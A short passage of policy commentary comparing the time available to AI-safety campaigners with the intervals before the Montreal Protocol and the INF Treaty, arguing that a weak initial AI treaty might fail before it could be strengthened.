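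AI campaigners may have less time than these earlier campaigns had. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. The INF Treaty came seven years and eight months after Forsberg and her allies published their call for a nuclear freeze, and it did much less than they had asked for. The same interval after the pause letter of March 2023 ends in November 2030, and some experts expect superintelligence to exist by then. Governments could start with a weak ozone treaty and strengthen it later because the ozone layer can recover. If AI campaigners are right about superintelligence, a weak AI treaty might fail before governments could strengthen it.
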